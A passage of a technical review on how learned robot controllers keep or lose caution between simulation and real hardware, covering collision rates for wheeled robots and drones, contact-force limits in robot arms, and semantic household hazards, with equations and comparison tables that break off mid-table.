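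Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tried the two versions on two wheeled robots and a Unitree Go2 quadruped, in four cluttered indoor settings. The version with the usual training got stuck in two settings and collided in the other two, while the new version reached its goal in all four. They call the evidence on sudden obstacles qualitative and give no trial counts for any of the physical tests, so the results can't be used to calculate a collision rate.

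### Which collision rates can be compared

Some physical tests of wheeled robots measure transfer without measuring collisions. In *Sim-to-real reinforcement learning applied to end-to-end vehicle control*, Kalapos, Gór and colleagues (2020) trained a small camera-guided robot to drive on a miniature two-lane road. It covered an average of 15.6 metres in six real runs, compared with 15.5 metres in a matching simulation. But it drove only 7.0 of those 15.6 metres in the correct lane, and the rest on the side meant for oncoming traffic. They also trained a policy to keep its distance from a slower vehicle ahead, which is closer to caution in the sense used here, but they report only simulation results for it.

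Where studies do count collisions, they count different events.

| Test | What counts as contact | What it does to the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BARN, physical final | Any touch, including a light graze | The run fails |
| TurtleBot4, Wang, Lian and Zhang | Any collision | The run fails, as does a search that never finds the object |
| LoCoBot, Kadian and colleagues | The robot's bump sensors stop it | None, up to 40 collisions, if the robot still arrives |
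| Six simulated agents, Pham and colleagues | The floor map shortens a forward movement | Reported separately from success |

Pham and colleagues found that only three of the papers they surveyed on this kind of navigation stated whether the simulator let agents slide, so readers often can't tell which rule applied to a published success rate.

Even when the definitions match, differences in route length make success rates hard to compare. Suppose a robot touches something at random, once every 50 metres on average. It would finish about 90% of 5-metre trips without contact but only 37% of 50-metre trips, although it is equally careful on both. The share of ETP-R1's successes that were dirty rose from 41.7% to 79.1% on a second set of longer simulated routes, though the simulated robot's body and camera were also different. A rate per metre would remove some of this effect, but none of the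 success rates above is calculated that way.

The course matters at least as much. In the 500 real trials described earlier, a learned policy drove a Clearpath Jackal to its goal 90.0% of the time, in a laboratory laid out like its simulation. The Temple policy reached the goal in 2 of 9 trials with the same model of robot, on BARN courses with gaps a few centimetres wider than the robot's body. The difference between these results mostly reflects the greater difficulty of the BARN courses.

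The safest comparisons are between controllers that ran on the same robot over the same course, such as the three BARN finalists. The next safest are between one controller's simulated and physical results on the same measure. Collision-free success rates allow only a rough comparison of this kind for the BARN entries and the TurtleBot4, because the simulated and physical courses differed. Temple's learned policy fell from at least 96.6% in simulation to 22% on the physical robot, and the TurtleBot4's baseline fell from 53.5% to 0. The two systems that did well on hardware had both changed since simulation. The Texas team had tuned its planner for each course, and the full TurtleBot4 method had added a laser.

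## Drone obstacle avoidance in real flight

Sadeghi and Levine (2016), in *CAD2RL*, taught a small drone to fly along real hallways by training it only in simulated ones with random textures, lighting and furniture. It sensed obstacles with one colour camera. The reward at each step rose with the distance to the nearest obstacle, up to a small threshold, and was zero in a collision. The drone flew 164 metres in one university building with six collisions, and 55 metres in another with four. A simpler network, trained only to recognise a metre of free space, had 13 and seven collisions over nearly the same distances. In another flight the drone crashed into a glass door that reflected the hallway.

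The camera showed an open hallway where the door was, so keeping further from visible obstacles would not have helped. A drone can also see an obstacle and still be unable to stop. If it flies at speed v, reacts after time t and brakes with deceleration a, it needs

stopping distance = vt + v²/(2a)

Suppose a drone reacts in 0.15 seconds and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 25 centimetres to stop from 1 metre per second, and 3.25 metres to stop from 5 metres per second. If its camera can detect a bare branch only from 2 metres away, flying among branches at 5 metres per second is a failure of caution, because the drone could have slowed down. But a drone hit by a ball thrown from 2 metres away may have had no safe option.

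### A clearance limit trained with gradients

In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026) give their policy the position and radius of every obstacle, both in training and in flight, so a failure to detect an obstacle can't cause a collision. The drone must fly towards a target at up to 1 metre per second without its centre entering any of four upright cylinders.

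They trained the policy in a differentiable simulator, which can calculate how a small change in any of the policy's parameters would change the drone's path. Suppose the drone passes 10 centimetres from a pillar at step 120. The calculation works backwards from that distance, through the drone's motion at steps 119, 118 and so on, to the commands that caused it. The training algorithm uses the resulting gradient to adjust each parameter to widen the gap. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds the wider path by trial and error.

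The cost at each step depends on the clearance s, the distance in metres from the drone's centre to the nearest obstacle's surface. Outside an obstacle, the cost is close to e^(−4s), which gives 0.05 at 75 centimetres, 0.30 at 30 centimetres and about 1 at the surface. Inside, it keeps rising but never exceeds 2. When Tan's team tried an uncapped cost, the weight λ on the cost kept rising throughout training, because deep collisions raised it sharply while safe flights barely lowered it.

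A cumulative cost can hide a brief collision. Imagine two flights of 300 steps, one that stays 30 centimetres from a pillar throughout and one that stays 75 centimetres away except for three steps at the surface. Their total costs are 90 and about 18, so the flight that touched the pillar looks five times safer. Tan and colleagues combine the steps with a formula that gives most weight to the worst ones:

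C = (1/20) × log(average over steps of e^(20cₜ))

where cₜ is the cost at step t. The steady flight now scores 0.30 and the one that touched scores 0.77. They combine the 256 simulated flights in each training batch in a similar way, though with less weight on the worst, and limit the result to 0.35. That still leaves room for some collisions. If 98 of 100 flights score 0.1 and two score 1, the combined score is about 0.30, which is within the limit.

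Next they compared this adjustable λ with fixed values in 10,240 simulated scenarios. A run counted as reaching the goal even if the drone had flown through an obstacle on the way.

| Weight λ on the obstacle cost | Reached the goal | Entered an obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed at 4 | 100% | 99.2% |
| Fixed at 16 | 67.9% | 8.7% |
| Fixed at 32 | 19.4% | 0.3% |
| Adjusted in training, ending at 2.29 | 100% | 0.4% |

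The adjusted weight λ started at 8 and ended below 4, yet the policy almost always avoided the obstacles. The heavier penalty early on probably led the policy to find paths around the cylinders, which it kept using as the penalty fell.

B2N, an existing method with a fixed penalty and a differently shaped cost, was more cautious than the constrained policy. It also reached every goal, with no collisions, and in 95% of runs it kept at least 66 centimetres of clearance, compared with 1.8 centimetres for the constrained policy. The constrained policy did the flying task better, with a task cost 31% lower. With eight cylinders and narrower gaps, it reached the goal in 99.0% of runs and B2N in only 58.3%, but in the worst 5% of the constrained policy's runs, the drone went at least 19 centimetres into an obstacle.

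### From the training simulator to a real drone

The training simulator assumes that the drone reaches, by the next step, whatever turning rate the policy commands. Tan's team then ran the policy in Gazebo, a simulator with more detailed physics, where PX4, a widely used flight controller, had to produce the commanded rate. They flew 100 trajectories there and repeated 10 of them on a real quadrotor.

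| Same policy, no further training | Training simulator | Gazebo | Real drone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error in following the commanded velocity | 0.068 | 0.077 | 0.096 |
| Obstacle cost (training limit 0.35) | 0.669 | 0.863 | 0.836 |
| Average deepest incursion | 0.1 mm | 18.8 mm | none |

In Gazebo the flying error rose by 13%, and the average deepest incursion went from almost nothing to nearly 2 centimetres, with a worst case of 9.71 centimetres. Tan and colleagues suggest that unmodelled noise and the controller's response caused this. That would fit Rabiei and colleagues' analysis of lagging controllers, except that this policy had hardly any safety margin to use up.

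The policy also exceeded its limit in the training simulator, where its cost on these flights was 0.669, so only the rise to 0.836 in real flight could be a loss in transfer. The real flights had no incursions, but a cost of 0.836 means that in at least one of them the drone's centre came within about 5 centimetres of a cylinder's surface. The cylinders were virtual, with physical objects standing in for them. Had that cylinder been a real pillar of exactly the same size, the drone's arms or rotors would have hit it.

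The longer physical test was a circuit of 12 legs around and between four cylinders of 0.71 metres radius. The drone reached all 12 goals and stayed clear of the cylinders on 11 legs, but on the other its centre went 8 centimetres into one. The narrowest gap between cylinders was 1.01 metres, compared with at least 1.4 metres in training, so the tighter course or the real drone's dynamics could have caused the intrusion.

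The intrusion was a failure of caution, because the policy had learned to pass too close to obstacles to allow for the errors of a real flight. The drone had not missed an obstacle or flown too fast to see one. Vicon motion-capture cameras and its own motion sensors tracked its position, the obstacles were known, and it flew at about 1 metre per second. Tan and colleagues leave vision to future work, so it is unknown whether the policy would be as precise with a camera.

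### Enlarging the obstacles

They propose training with obstacles larger than the real ones by about the size of the observed error. If the policy treats a 70-centimetre cylinder as an 80-centimetre one and cuts 97.1 millimetres into the enlarged cylinder, it still misses the real surface by about 3 millimetres. They also suggest enlarging the obstacles reported to the finished policy, which needs no retraining. They do not report testing either method.

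Like the joint limits that Lee and colleagues chose, this builds the margin into the definition of harm, and both the margin and the error it has to absorb are distances. But errors larger than the worst in 100 flights are possible, and the margin in this example covers only the drone's centre. If the drone extends 20 centimetres from its centre, each obstacle's radius has to grow by about 30 centimetres. The 1.01-metre gap would then appear to the policy as about 40 centimetres, and it might take a long detour or stop. Enlarging obstacles after training is also a problem because every cylinder in training had the same radius, so the policy has never responded to a wider one.

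Some drone systems already use enlargement. In *Reinforcement Learning for Collision-free Flight Exploiting Deep Collision Encoding* (Kulkarni and Alexis, 2024), a separate network learns to convert each depth image, before the policy receives it, into one in which a point counts as free only if the whole drone would fit there. *ClearNav*, described below, used a collision radius of 0.30 metres in training and 0.25 in testing, which amounts to 5 centimetres of padding. Neither project compares its policy with one trained without enlargement, so there is no estimate of how much the margin helps on hardware.

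### Balls thrown at a drone

In *OmniRisk*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that built ABS, threw objects at their drone. The drone carries a LiDAR that scans all around it, and separate software detects moving objects and estimates their velocities. A network then scores 36 possible paths, and the drone follows the one with the best combined score. The network was trained by supervised learning to reproduce scores calculated in simulation. The calculated risk is higher for paths that bring the drone close to an approaching object, and fades once the object is moving away.

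The drone made 50 flights for each kind of object, indoors and outdoors. A flight succeeded if the drone reached its goal in time without touching anything.

| Successful flights | Indoors | Outdoors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tennis ball | 94% | 90% |
| Plush toy | 92% | 88% |
| Foam basketball | 86% | 82% |

The foam ball reflects the laser weakly. He, Liu and colleagues report that the tracking software confirmed it late or lost it in flight, and they blame this for the lower scores. At their highest closing speed, 15 metres per second, a ball covers 75 centimetres in each 0.05-second planning cycle, so a delay of a few cycles can leave the drone too little time to turn even if it chooses the right manoeuvre. The extra failures with the foam ball therefore came from late or lost tracking. They are failures of caution only if the drone should have expected a ball it had not yet detected.

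In simulation, the full system hit a moving obstacle in 4% of runs. The rate rose to 47% when the team retrained the system without information about which points were moving and how fast, and to 42% when the system had that information but never learned the risk of moving obstacles. Because these two rates are similar, a collision count alone isn't enough to tell whether a drone failed to perceive the danger or hadn't learned to avoid it. The team did not fly either reduced version on hardware, so the real flights can't show how much of the dodging came from learned risk.

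### Tiny drones with event cameras

Each pixel of an event camera records changes in brightness as they happen, so the camera works in dim light and has little blur. In *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation*, Ou, Lopez and colleagues (2026) put one on a 56-gram drone with all the computing on board. The drone reached its goal without touching anything in 5 of 5 flights in a course of poles and boxes, 5 of 6 in a longer course with plants and screens, and 4 of 6 in a compact arena with tight passages, where both crashes happened in cluttered pockets.

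Simulation results suggest that perception was the weak point. A policy trained the same way but with perfect distance readings reached the goal in 100% of plain rooms and 97% of rooms with patterned walls and floors. The event-camera policy reached it in 83% and 70%, respectively. Its training simulator drew events mainly at the edges of objects, so 15% of the image was active, compared with 66% in a recording from a real flight. Patterns on a real wall may have looked like obstacles or made actual obstacles harder to detect.

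Those crashes are hard to call lost caution, because the training gave the policy little reason to keep its distance. The drone lost 10 points for a crash and earned 30 for reaching the goal. It also lost points for coming within 80 centimetres of an obstacle, but it got almost all of them back on moving away, so a safe pass at 20 centimetres barely lowered its score. Much of the incentive to avoid obstacles came from losing the 30 points when a crash ended the flight, which makes obstacle avoidance here mostly task skill in the sense used in this report.

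In *Learning Event-based Obstacle Avoidance via Differentiable Simulation*, Shou, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested another event-camera policy in real flight. The drone passed a single fixed obstacle without touching it in 7 of 8 flights with a velocity estimate and in 3 of 3 without one. In simulation, the policy compared less favorably with a depth-camera method at low speed than at high speed. Slow motion triggers fewer events, so a drone that slows down to be careful also gets less information from its camera.

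### What speed does to a collision count

With most other sensors, flying slowly gives a policy more time to react. Sadeghi and Levine's drone covered 164 metres in about 12 minutes, or 0.23 metres per second, roughly a sixth of walking pace. It hit something every 27 metres on average. At 2.7 metres per second, a drone with the same collision rate per metre would hit something every ten seconds, with over 100 times the kinetic energy for the same mass.

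In simulation, Kulkarni and Alexis's policy flew at up to 1.5 metres per second and crashed in 5.0% of runs with five obstacles and 21.8% with 30. Their real course was denser than the training rooms, so they reduced the maximum speed to 1.2 metres per second and limited how fast the drone could turn. Part of the caution in the real flights therefore came from limits they set by hand. They describe safe flights through the clutter but don't say how many trials they ran.

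Azad, Huang and Li (2026), in *ClearNav*, tried to teach a drone when to slow down. They argue that most collisions happen when a drone moves in a direction that its forward-facing camera doesn't cover. Their training rewards the drone for pointing its camera along its path and penalises sideways flight. It also adds a cost at each step:

cost = speed × e^(−2 × distance beyond a safety radius)

At 3 metres per second, the penalty is 3 at the safety radius and 0.4 one metre beyond it, so the drone can reduce the penalty by slowing down near obstacles while still flying fast in the open.

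In 2,304 simulated flights through 18 kinds of unfamiliar scene, collisions fell from 8.2% with an earlier policy to 2.9% with ClearNav. Average speed rose from 2.24 to 3.39 metres per second, so slower flying can't explain the drop in collisions. But ClearNav had also trained on a wider range of commanded speeds, and three parts of the reward had changed at once. To isolate the speed cost, Azad and colleagues compared the earlier policy with a version that added only that cost, giving both the same commands in 512 flights each. Collisions fell from 8.4% to 2.6%, and average speed again rose, from 2.04 to 2.73 metres per second. This is good evidence, from simulation, that the cost taught caution. But average speed over a whole flight doesn't show how fast the drone flew near obstacles, where speed matters.

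The same speed cost made no measurable difference on scenes like those in training, where the collision rate was about 1% with or without it. Its effect appeared only in unfamiliar layouts and was much weaker when the obstacles moved. Across 11 scenarios with moving obstacles, ClearNav's collision rate was 26.1%, compared with 36.0% for the earlier policy, a difference that could be due to chance. Azad and colleagues point out that when something approaches at 5 metres per second, the safe response may be to speed up, so a drone that has learned to slow down near objects could respond wrongly.

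ClearNav provides little evidence from real flights. On a course with four obstacles, the drone went round the first, turned to clear a wider one and reached its goal. The earlier policy flew too wide and grazed or crashed into the net around the flying area. Azad and colleagues report no trial counts or speeds for these flights. They consider such wide paths unsafe movement outside the camera's view, which would make the crash a failure of caution. However, their system treats any part of the depth image without a valid reading as open space, and a thin net may return few readings, so the drone may not have detected it.

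| Real flights | Speed | Recorded failures | Likely cause | Failure of caution? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sadeghi and Levine, hallways | About 0.23 m/s | 10 collisions in 219 m | Not diagnosed | Unclear |
| Tan and colleagues, 12-leg circuit | Up to 1.0 m/s commanded | 1 leg, by 8 cm | Passed too close | Yes |
| He, Liu and colleagues, thrown objects | Up to 15 m/s closing speed | 34 of 300 flights | Late or lost tracking of the foam ball; others not diagnosed | Mostly no |
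| Ou and colleagues, three arenas | Up to 3.5 m/s commanded | 3 of 17 flights | Probably perception | Probably not |
| Shou and colleagues, one obstacle | Not given | 1 of 11 flights | Not diagnosed | Unclear |
| Azad and colleagues, earlier policy | Not given | Not counted | Flew outside its view, or missed the net | Possibly |

Most of the speeds in the table are maximums, and none of the 2026 tests gives the drone's speed when it failed. The CAD2RL hallway test, from ten years earlier, is the only one of the six with real collision counts for two learned controllers at the same speed. But the drone had no destination, and its only task was to avoid collisions, so the result can't distinguish caution from skill at the task.

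## Force limits in robot arms

A drone can stay safe by touching nothing, but an arm that fits a peg into a hole has to push, so it must be careful not to push too hard. For a small part or a person's hand, the right force may be only a few newtons. A one-litre bottle of water weighs about ten newtons.

### A policy with a force threshold

In *FORGE*, Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained a policy in simulation for a Franka Panda, a research arm with seven joints, to push an 8-millimetre peg into a socket, mesh a gear with its neighbours and start a nut on a bolt. The arm's estimate of where the socket or bolt is can be wrong by up to 5 millimetres, so it has to search by touch. If it presses too hard while searching, the part can slip in the gripper or break.

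The policy receives a noisy reading of the contact force and a threshold F_th, the force it should not exceed. In training, it loses reward whenever it goes over:

penalty = −β × max(0, ‖F‖ − F_th)

where ‖F‖ is the size of the contact force and β is the price of each excess newton, 0.2 for the peg and 0.05 for the gear and the nut. With a threshold of 7 newtons, a step at 6 newtons costs nothing, and a step at 12 newtons costs the peg policy 1 point. Training varies the threshold between 5 and 10 newtons, so an engineer can choose a value later without retraining. This is a penalty and not a cost limit, because nothing caps how often or how far the force may exceed the threshold.

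For many parts a low threshold is enough. Some, such as plastic buckles that snap shut, need a hard push, and the engineer may not know how hard. FORGE policies therefore also learn to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether the task has succeeded. During training, they lose reward equal to the difference between this estimate and the truth. The robot can then find its own threshold:

1. It tries the task with a threshold of 7.5 newtons.
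2. If time runs out before the policy predicts success, it raises the threshold by 5 newtons and tries again.
3. It stops when the policy predicts success.

Noseworthy and colleagues tested this on a real buckle that needs 15 newtons to close, allowing up to three attempts per run. The buckle closed in all ten runs, nine times on the third attempt, at a threshold of 17.5 newtons. In the other run it closed on the second attempt, so the policy must have pushed harder than its threshold of 12.5 newtons. In two runs the policy did not detect that the buckle had closed, and with a fourth attempt the robot would have pushed even harder on a closed buckle. The procedure also raises the threshold whether a part is jammed or just needs more force, so it protects the part only if someone caps the threshold.

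### Success and peak force with and without the penalty

In the main experiment, the arm made 45 attempts at each task with each method, 855 in all. The comparison methods included FORGE trained without the force penalty and IndustReal, an earlier method whose policies get no force readings. The controller that carries out the policy's commands acts like a spring, and one of its gains is its stiffness, measured in newtons per metre.

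| Real arm, 45 attempts each | Peg: success | Peg: mean / peak force | Gear: success | Gear: mean / peak force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FORGE, stiffness 600 | 84% | 5.5 / 12.8 N | 98% | 8.0 / 15.1 N |
| No force penalty, stiffness 600 | 71% | 10.7 / 16.6 N | 73% | 9.5 / 15.7 N |
| No force penalty, stiffness 400 | 64% | 6.9 / 11.9 N | 82% | 6.5 / 11.0 N |
| IndustReal | 82% | 9.5 / 21.2 N | 87% | 9.8 / 20.5 N |

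At a stiffness of 600, the two versions of FORGE ran on the same controller and differed only in the training penalty. On the peg, the penalty halved the mean force and lowered the peak force (the highest in each attempt, averaged over attempts) by nearly a quarter. On the gear, the mean force fell by 1.5 newtons, but the peaks were too close to tell apart. Success rose on both tasks, from 65 of 90 attempts to 82. On the nut, the policies trained without the penalty always let it slip out of the gripper, so there are no figures for them. With the penalty, FORGE succeeded in 69% of attempts on the nut.

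This comparison isolates the effect of learned caution better than He and colleagues' collision tests on the Go1, which included no policy trained without a collision penalty. It also shows that caution helps with the task, because an attempt fails if the part slips. The task reward alone did not teach the policy to be gentle enough, perhaps because hard pushing does less harm to a simulated part than to a real one.

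The threshold did not cap peak force. FORGE's average peak forces were between 12.8 and 15.1 newtons on the three tasks, although no training threshold for those tasks was above 10 newtons. Noseworthy and colleagues base their claim that the policy respects its threshold on a comparison between a 7.5-newton threshold and the *mean* force in each attempt, but a single peak can crack a part even if the mean is low.

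A softer controller, with a stiffness of 400 and no penalty, lowered peak forces more than FORGE's learned penalty did on both tasks. However, the arm succeeded in only 66 of 90 attempts, about the same as with the stiffer controller and no penalty. With the learned penalty, the arm could keep the force fairly low and still finish the job.

### Why contact force is hard to transfer

Imagine that the tip of an arm, with an effective mass of 1 kilogram, touches a surface at 0.1 metres per second. If the surface behaves like a spring of stiffness k, the peak force is

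F = v√(mk)

where v is the speed and m the mass. Here are three invented surfaces:

| Surface stiffness | Peak force | Time to stop and rebound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 N/m (soft) | 3 N | 99 ms |
| 10,000 N/m | 10 N | 31 ms |
| 1,000,000 N/m (hard) | 100 N | 3 ms |

The arm moves the same way before contact whether the surface is soft, medium or hard, but the contact force depends on the surface's stiffness. A simulator has to assume a stiffness, and if that assumption is wrong by a factor of 100, the simulated force is wrong by a factor of 10. A policy that learned to stay just under 10 newtons on the medium surface would apply nearly 100 newtons to a hard surface 100 times as stiff.

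The real force is also hard to measure. A sensor that reports every 4 milliseconds can miss a 3-millisecond peak, and a filter that smooths out noise will flatten it. The FORGE policy issues commands 15 times a second, so a peak that short is over long before the policy can respond. Its force readings come from torque sensors in the arm's joints, where friction can hide part of the force at the tip. Solo-12's foot-force limit also involves brief impacts.

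The controller's gains also change the force. If the policy sets a target 2 centimetres beyond the surface, a controller with a stiffness of 600 newtons per metre presses with 12 newtons, and one with a stiffness of 800 presses with 16. In simulation, IndustReal's controller could apply at most about 3 newtons, so the policy never had to learn to limit its force. On the real arm, the engineers raised the gains until the controller could apply 15 newtons or more, and its average peak forces in the FORGE experiments were above 20 newtons.

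FORGE deals with this by varying the gains in training and hiding them from the policy, which must use the force it senses to judge how far to push. In 180 further attempts at the peg task, Noseworthy and colleagues changed the stiffness of the real controller in five steps. The mean force stayed low at every setting when the policy had force readings, but often exceeded the threshold at the stiffer settings when it did not. On the nut task, removing the force readings cut the success rate from 69% to 40%. For this kind of caution, sensing force on the real robot matters about as much as penalising excessive force in simulation.

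### Taking a screw from a person's palm

Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ContactRL*, trained a UR3e, a small industrial arm, to pick screws and other small objects out of a person's open hand. The gripper can hardly avoid touching the skin, so they set a limit of 50 newtons on the contact force. When the gripper touches the hand with force F, the reward includes a safety term:

50 − F

This penalty term has two cases, one for forces up to the limit and one for forces above it, but both simplify to the same expression. The limit therefore has little effect on what the policy learns. Each extra newton adds the same penalty at 5 newtons as at 55, so the penalty encourages the policy to be much gentler than the limit requires. FORGE's penalty, by contrast, is zero below its threshold.

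The simulated hand is a flat plate with a mass of half a kilogram. Mulkana and colleagues argue that its mass and friction are enough to mimic the physics of a real hand. But the plate has no fingers to pinch or flesh to compress, and it can't flinch or push back as a person might.

A policy trained only to reach the object exceeded 50 newtons of force in 52% of 1,000 simulated attempts. Adding the safety term lowered this to 13%, and the full reward, which also discouraged jerky motion and fast approaches, lowered it to 0.2%. SAC-Lagrangian, a standard constrained method, also exceeded the limit in 0.2% of attempts but succeeded in only 56%, compared with 87% for ContactRL.

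Twelve volunteers then held out five kinds of object in two positions, with three trials of each combination, for 360 pickups in total. The force stayed under 10 newtons in every pickup and under 7 in 95% of them. The sensor was in the robot's wrist, so it measured the total force perpendicular to the palm and not the pressure at any point on the skin. A hard gripper pressing a screw into the palm could hurt at a force that would be harmless over a wider area. Mulkana and colleagues plan to consider contact area in future work.

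Some of the caution may have come from the volunteers. The researchers had told them to act carefully, and some moved their hands to help the robot, which in separate tests came within a centimetre of its target only half the time. Mulkana and colleagues write that these adjustments did not affect the force readings, but they also found clear differences between volunteers, which they attribute partly to how people positioned their hands. Their statistical test seems to cover only eight of the twelve volunteers, judging by its degrees of freedom.

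In every physical trial, a fixed shield also slowed any command that would give the gripper more than 0.30 joules of kinetic energy. Using Mulkana and colleagues' figure of 0.93 kilograms, that means a top speed of about 0.8 metres per second. They describe this protection as independent of how the hand responds, but the spring formula suggests that it depends on the contact stiffness, k. A gripper with 0.30 joules of energy produces a peak force of √(2 × 0.30 × k), which stays below 50 newtons only if k is under about 4,200 newtons per metre. The energy cap also does not limit the force from an arm that presses slowly and keeps pressing.

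The experiments with volunteers included neither the policy without the safety term nor the cautious policy without its shield. That was sensible, but both could have been tested on a dummy hand with a force sensor. Without those tests, it is unclear how much the policy, the shield and the volunteers each contributed to the low forces.

### Fixed limits compared with learned restraint

Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025), in *SHaRe-RL*, kept forces low without training for it. They taught a UR3e to insert industrial connectors, learning directly on the real arm with help from a human operator. The reward in their main experiments depended only on success. A fixed rule between the policy and the motors limits the force that the policy can command:

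limit = F_max × [a + (1 − a)e^(−F/θ)]

where F is the measured contact force, F_max is the limit in free space (30 newtons), and a and θ are constants chosen by the engineer. With invented values of a = 0.12 and θ = 1.7, the limit is 30 newtons before contact, 11.7 when the sensor reads 2 newtons, and 3.7 when it reads 10. The limit falls as the force rises, and the two meet at 5 newtons.

To test the rule, Stranghöner and colleagues commanded the arm to press against a rigid stop with 20 newtons. In 20 trials, the force settled within 1 newton of the 5-newton target after 0.3 seconds on average. The force can be higher before then, because the rule limits the motors' force but can't remove the momentum of a moving arm. After that, the limit holds whatever force the policy commands.

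A soft controller does not by itself limit force. A spring with a stiffness of only 400 newtons per metre still pushes with 40 newtons if the policy sets its target 10 centimetres beyond the surface. FORGE avoids this by also restricting how far away the target can be. A cap that was equally strict at all times made insertions slower and less reliable. When a human operator controlled the arm under one, 90% of insertions succeeded, in 5.2 seconds on average, compared with 100% in 4.5 seconds under the adaptive rule.

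Fixed protection probably also explains much of an earlier result. In *A Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Contact-Rich Robot Manipulation*, Zhu, Kang and Chen (2022) trained a Franka Panda in simulation to wipe ink off a whiteboard, with a small early reward for keeping contact at less than 40 newtons. On the real arm, the force peaked at about 5 newtons. But a comparison system with a similar springy controller did about as well, and the researchers give 40 newtons as the arm's maximum force, so the robot could hardly have exceeded the limit.

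In a more revealing test, the board held a piece of black styrofoam, which the policy had never seen in training. The policy sent the arm the wrong way, into a plastic bottle that a researcher was holding. The learned behaviour had failed, but the controller, which detects contact along the arm and yields to it, kept the force to about a third of the comparison system's.

Kataoka, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *Bi-Manual Block Assembly via Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning*, provide better evidence of learned restraint. They trained two arms to join three magnetic blocks, penalising excessive force in simulation. When they set the force limit between block and floor at 3.0 or more, in the simulator's own units, the policies often triggered electrical faults on the real arms, so they used 2.5. They did not count the faults or measure any real forces, so this is only a rough measure of restraint.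 Stricter limits made learning harder. A policy needed 840 million training steps to reach 90% success in simulation with a limit of 5.0, and 1,420 million with a limit of 1.5. With a limit of 1.0, it had not learned the task after 3 billion steps. The final policy completed the task in 50% of 20 real trials, compared with over 90% in simulation.

*Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Safe Control with Force Sensing* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has a similar gap. An arm pushed a wooden block ten times with each of four training strategies, one of which had no force or touch sensing, and any collision counted as a failure. The strategies with force sensing succeeded more often, but the results include no force measurements from the real arm. The method also adds the sensor's reading directly to the robot's commands, so part of the arm's response to force is fixed rather than learned.

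| Arm test | Fixed protection on the real arm | Policy without force training on the same controller? | Forces measured on hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FORGE | Springy controller with restricted targets | Yes, 45 attempts each on peg and gear | Yes |
| ContactRL | Speed shield | Only in simulation | Yes, at the wrist |
| SHaRe-RL | Force limiter | Its own policy had no force penalty | Yes, in 20 collision tests |
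| Whiteboard wiping, Zhu and colleagues | Springy controller that yields to contact | No | Yes |
| Block assembly, Kataoka and colleagues | Operator could stop the arms | Only policies with looser limits, faults not counted | No |
| Block pushing, Lin, Zhang and colleagues | Force reflex and emergency stop | Yes, but the effect of the reflex is not separate | No |

Only FORGE both measured the forces and ran a matching policy without the force penalty. Its results suggest that engineers should use a fixed limiter to cap the force and learned restraint to complete the task under that cap. A limiter can't detect when a slightly misaligned gear needs a sideways nudge before a push.

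### Learning after transfer

A policy can also lose its caution after a successful transfer if it keeps learning on the real robot. Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, using a KUKA arm that had to reach targets and hold its position. A run ended with a cost if either of the two moving joints reached a set angle. They trained the policy in simulation with domain randomization, then continued training it on the real arm for 100 runs at each of four targets.

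When the updates used only the reward, the arm got slightly closer to its targets, but it learned to speed up, overshot, hit the joint limits and did not recover. When the updates also used the cost, the arm on average stayed within a cost limit ten times stricter than the one used in simulation. It slowed down near the target or, if the target was close to a joint limit, stayed away from it, which lowered its reward.

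Josifovski and colleagues also tried to stop the policy from forgetting its original training. They estimated how much each parameter mattered to the behaviour learned in simulation, then penalised changes to the important ones. The policy adapted more slowly with this penalty. Without it, the policy adapted well to the current target but did worse on the others.

In a harder task, the arm had to grasp a 5-centimetre box without hitting the stand. Adapting on the real arm with both the cost and the penalty on forgetting raised the success rate from 20% to 60% over five training seeds, which may mean as little as an increase from one successful grasp in five to three in five. These tests limited joint angles and collisions, not force, so it remains unknown whether a FORGE policy that kept learning from task reward alone would start to push harder.

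## Household hazards and the shortage of physical tests

A robot arm can push a fork into a slotted wooden block or into a live power strip with the same motion and the same few newtons of force. Limits on force, distance or speed would allow both actions or block both, but the second is dangerous because a metal fork conducts electricity. Researchers call hazards like this *semantic* because spotting them depends on the meaning of the scene and the task.

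Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety*, divide these hazards by what the robot should do about them. Putting a metal cup in a microwave is dangerous whatever path the arm takes, so the robot should refuse. Carrying coffee to a spot beside a laptop is dangerous only if the cup passes over the laptop, so the robot should go around. An ordinary obstacle-avoidance system treats the laptop only as a solid shape to avoid hitting, so it may carry the cup above it. In simulation, such a system delivered the cup in 40% of runs, but it delivered the cup without passing it over the laptop in only 10% of runs.

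A cost function can represent a semantic hazard, for example by returning 1 whenever the robot puts a metal object in a microwave and 0 otherwise. But someone has to write that rule, and then separate rules for forks and sockets and for bleach and ammonia.

### A cost limit in simulated homes

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied constrained reinforcement learning to a *vision-language-action model*, a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. They started with SPOC, which had learned to find and pick up household objects by imitating expert runs in simulated houses. They then fine-tuned it in simulation, using 150,000 computer-generated indoor scenes and a library of 800,000 objects. The robot incurred a cost of 1 for each of these events:

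- colliding in a tight corner
- hitting something it had seen earlier but could no longer see (a blind spot)
- disturbing fragile things near the object it was handling
- knocking down something precariously placed, such as a knife on the edge of a table
- touching an object on a list of dangerous equipment, such as a gas canister or a saw

The cost limit was 20% of the cost reached by FLaRe, an earlier method that fine-tunes the same starting model for task success alone. This relative limit still allows the robot to do up to a fifth as much harm as one trained only for task success.

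| Success rate / average cost per episode | FLaRe | FLaRe with costs subtracted from reward | SafeVLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find an object | 82.2% / 12.4 | 75.0% / 4.8 | 86.5% / 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% / 7.1 | 91.8% / 7.5 | 92.8% / 0.4 |
| Find it and pick it up | 60.5% / 43.4 | 45.0% / 18.2 | 63.7% / 8.1 |

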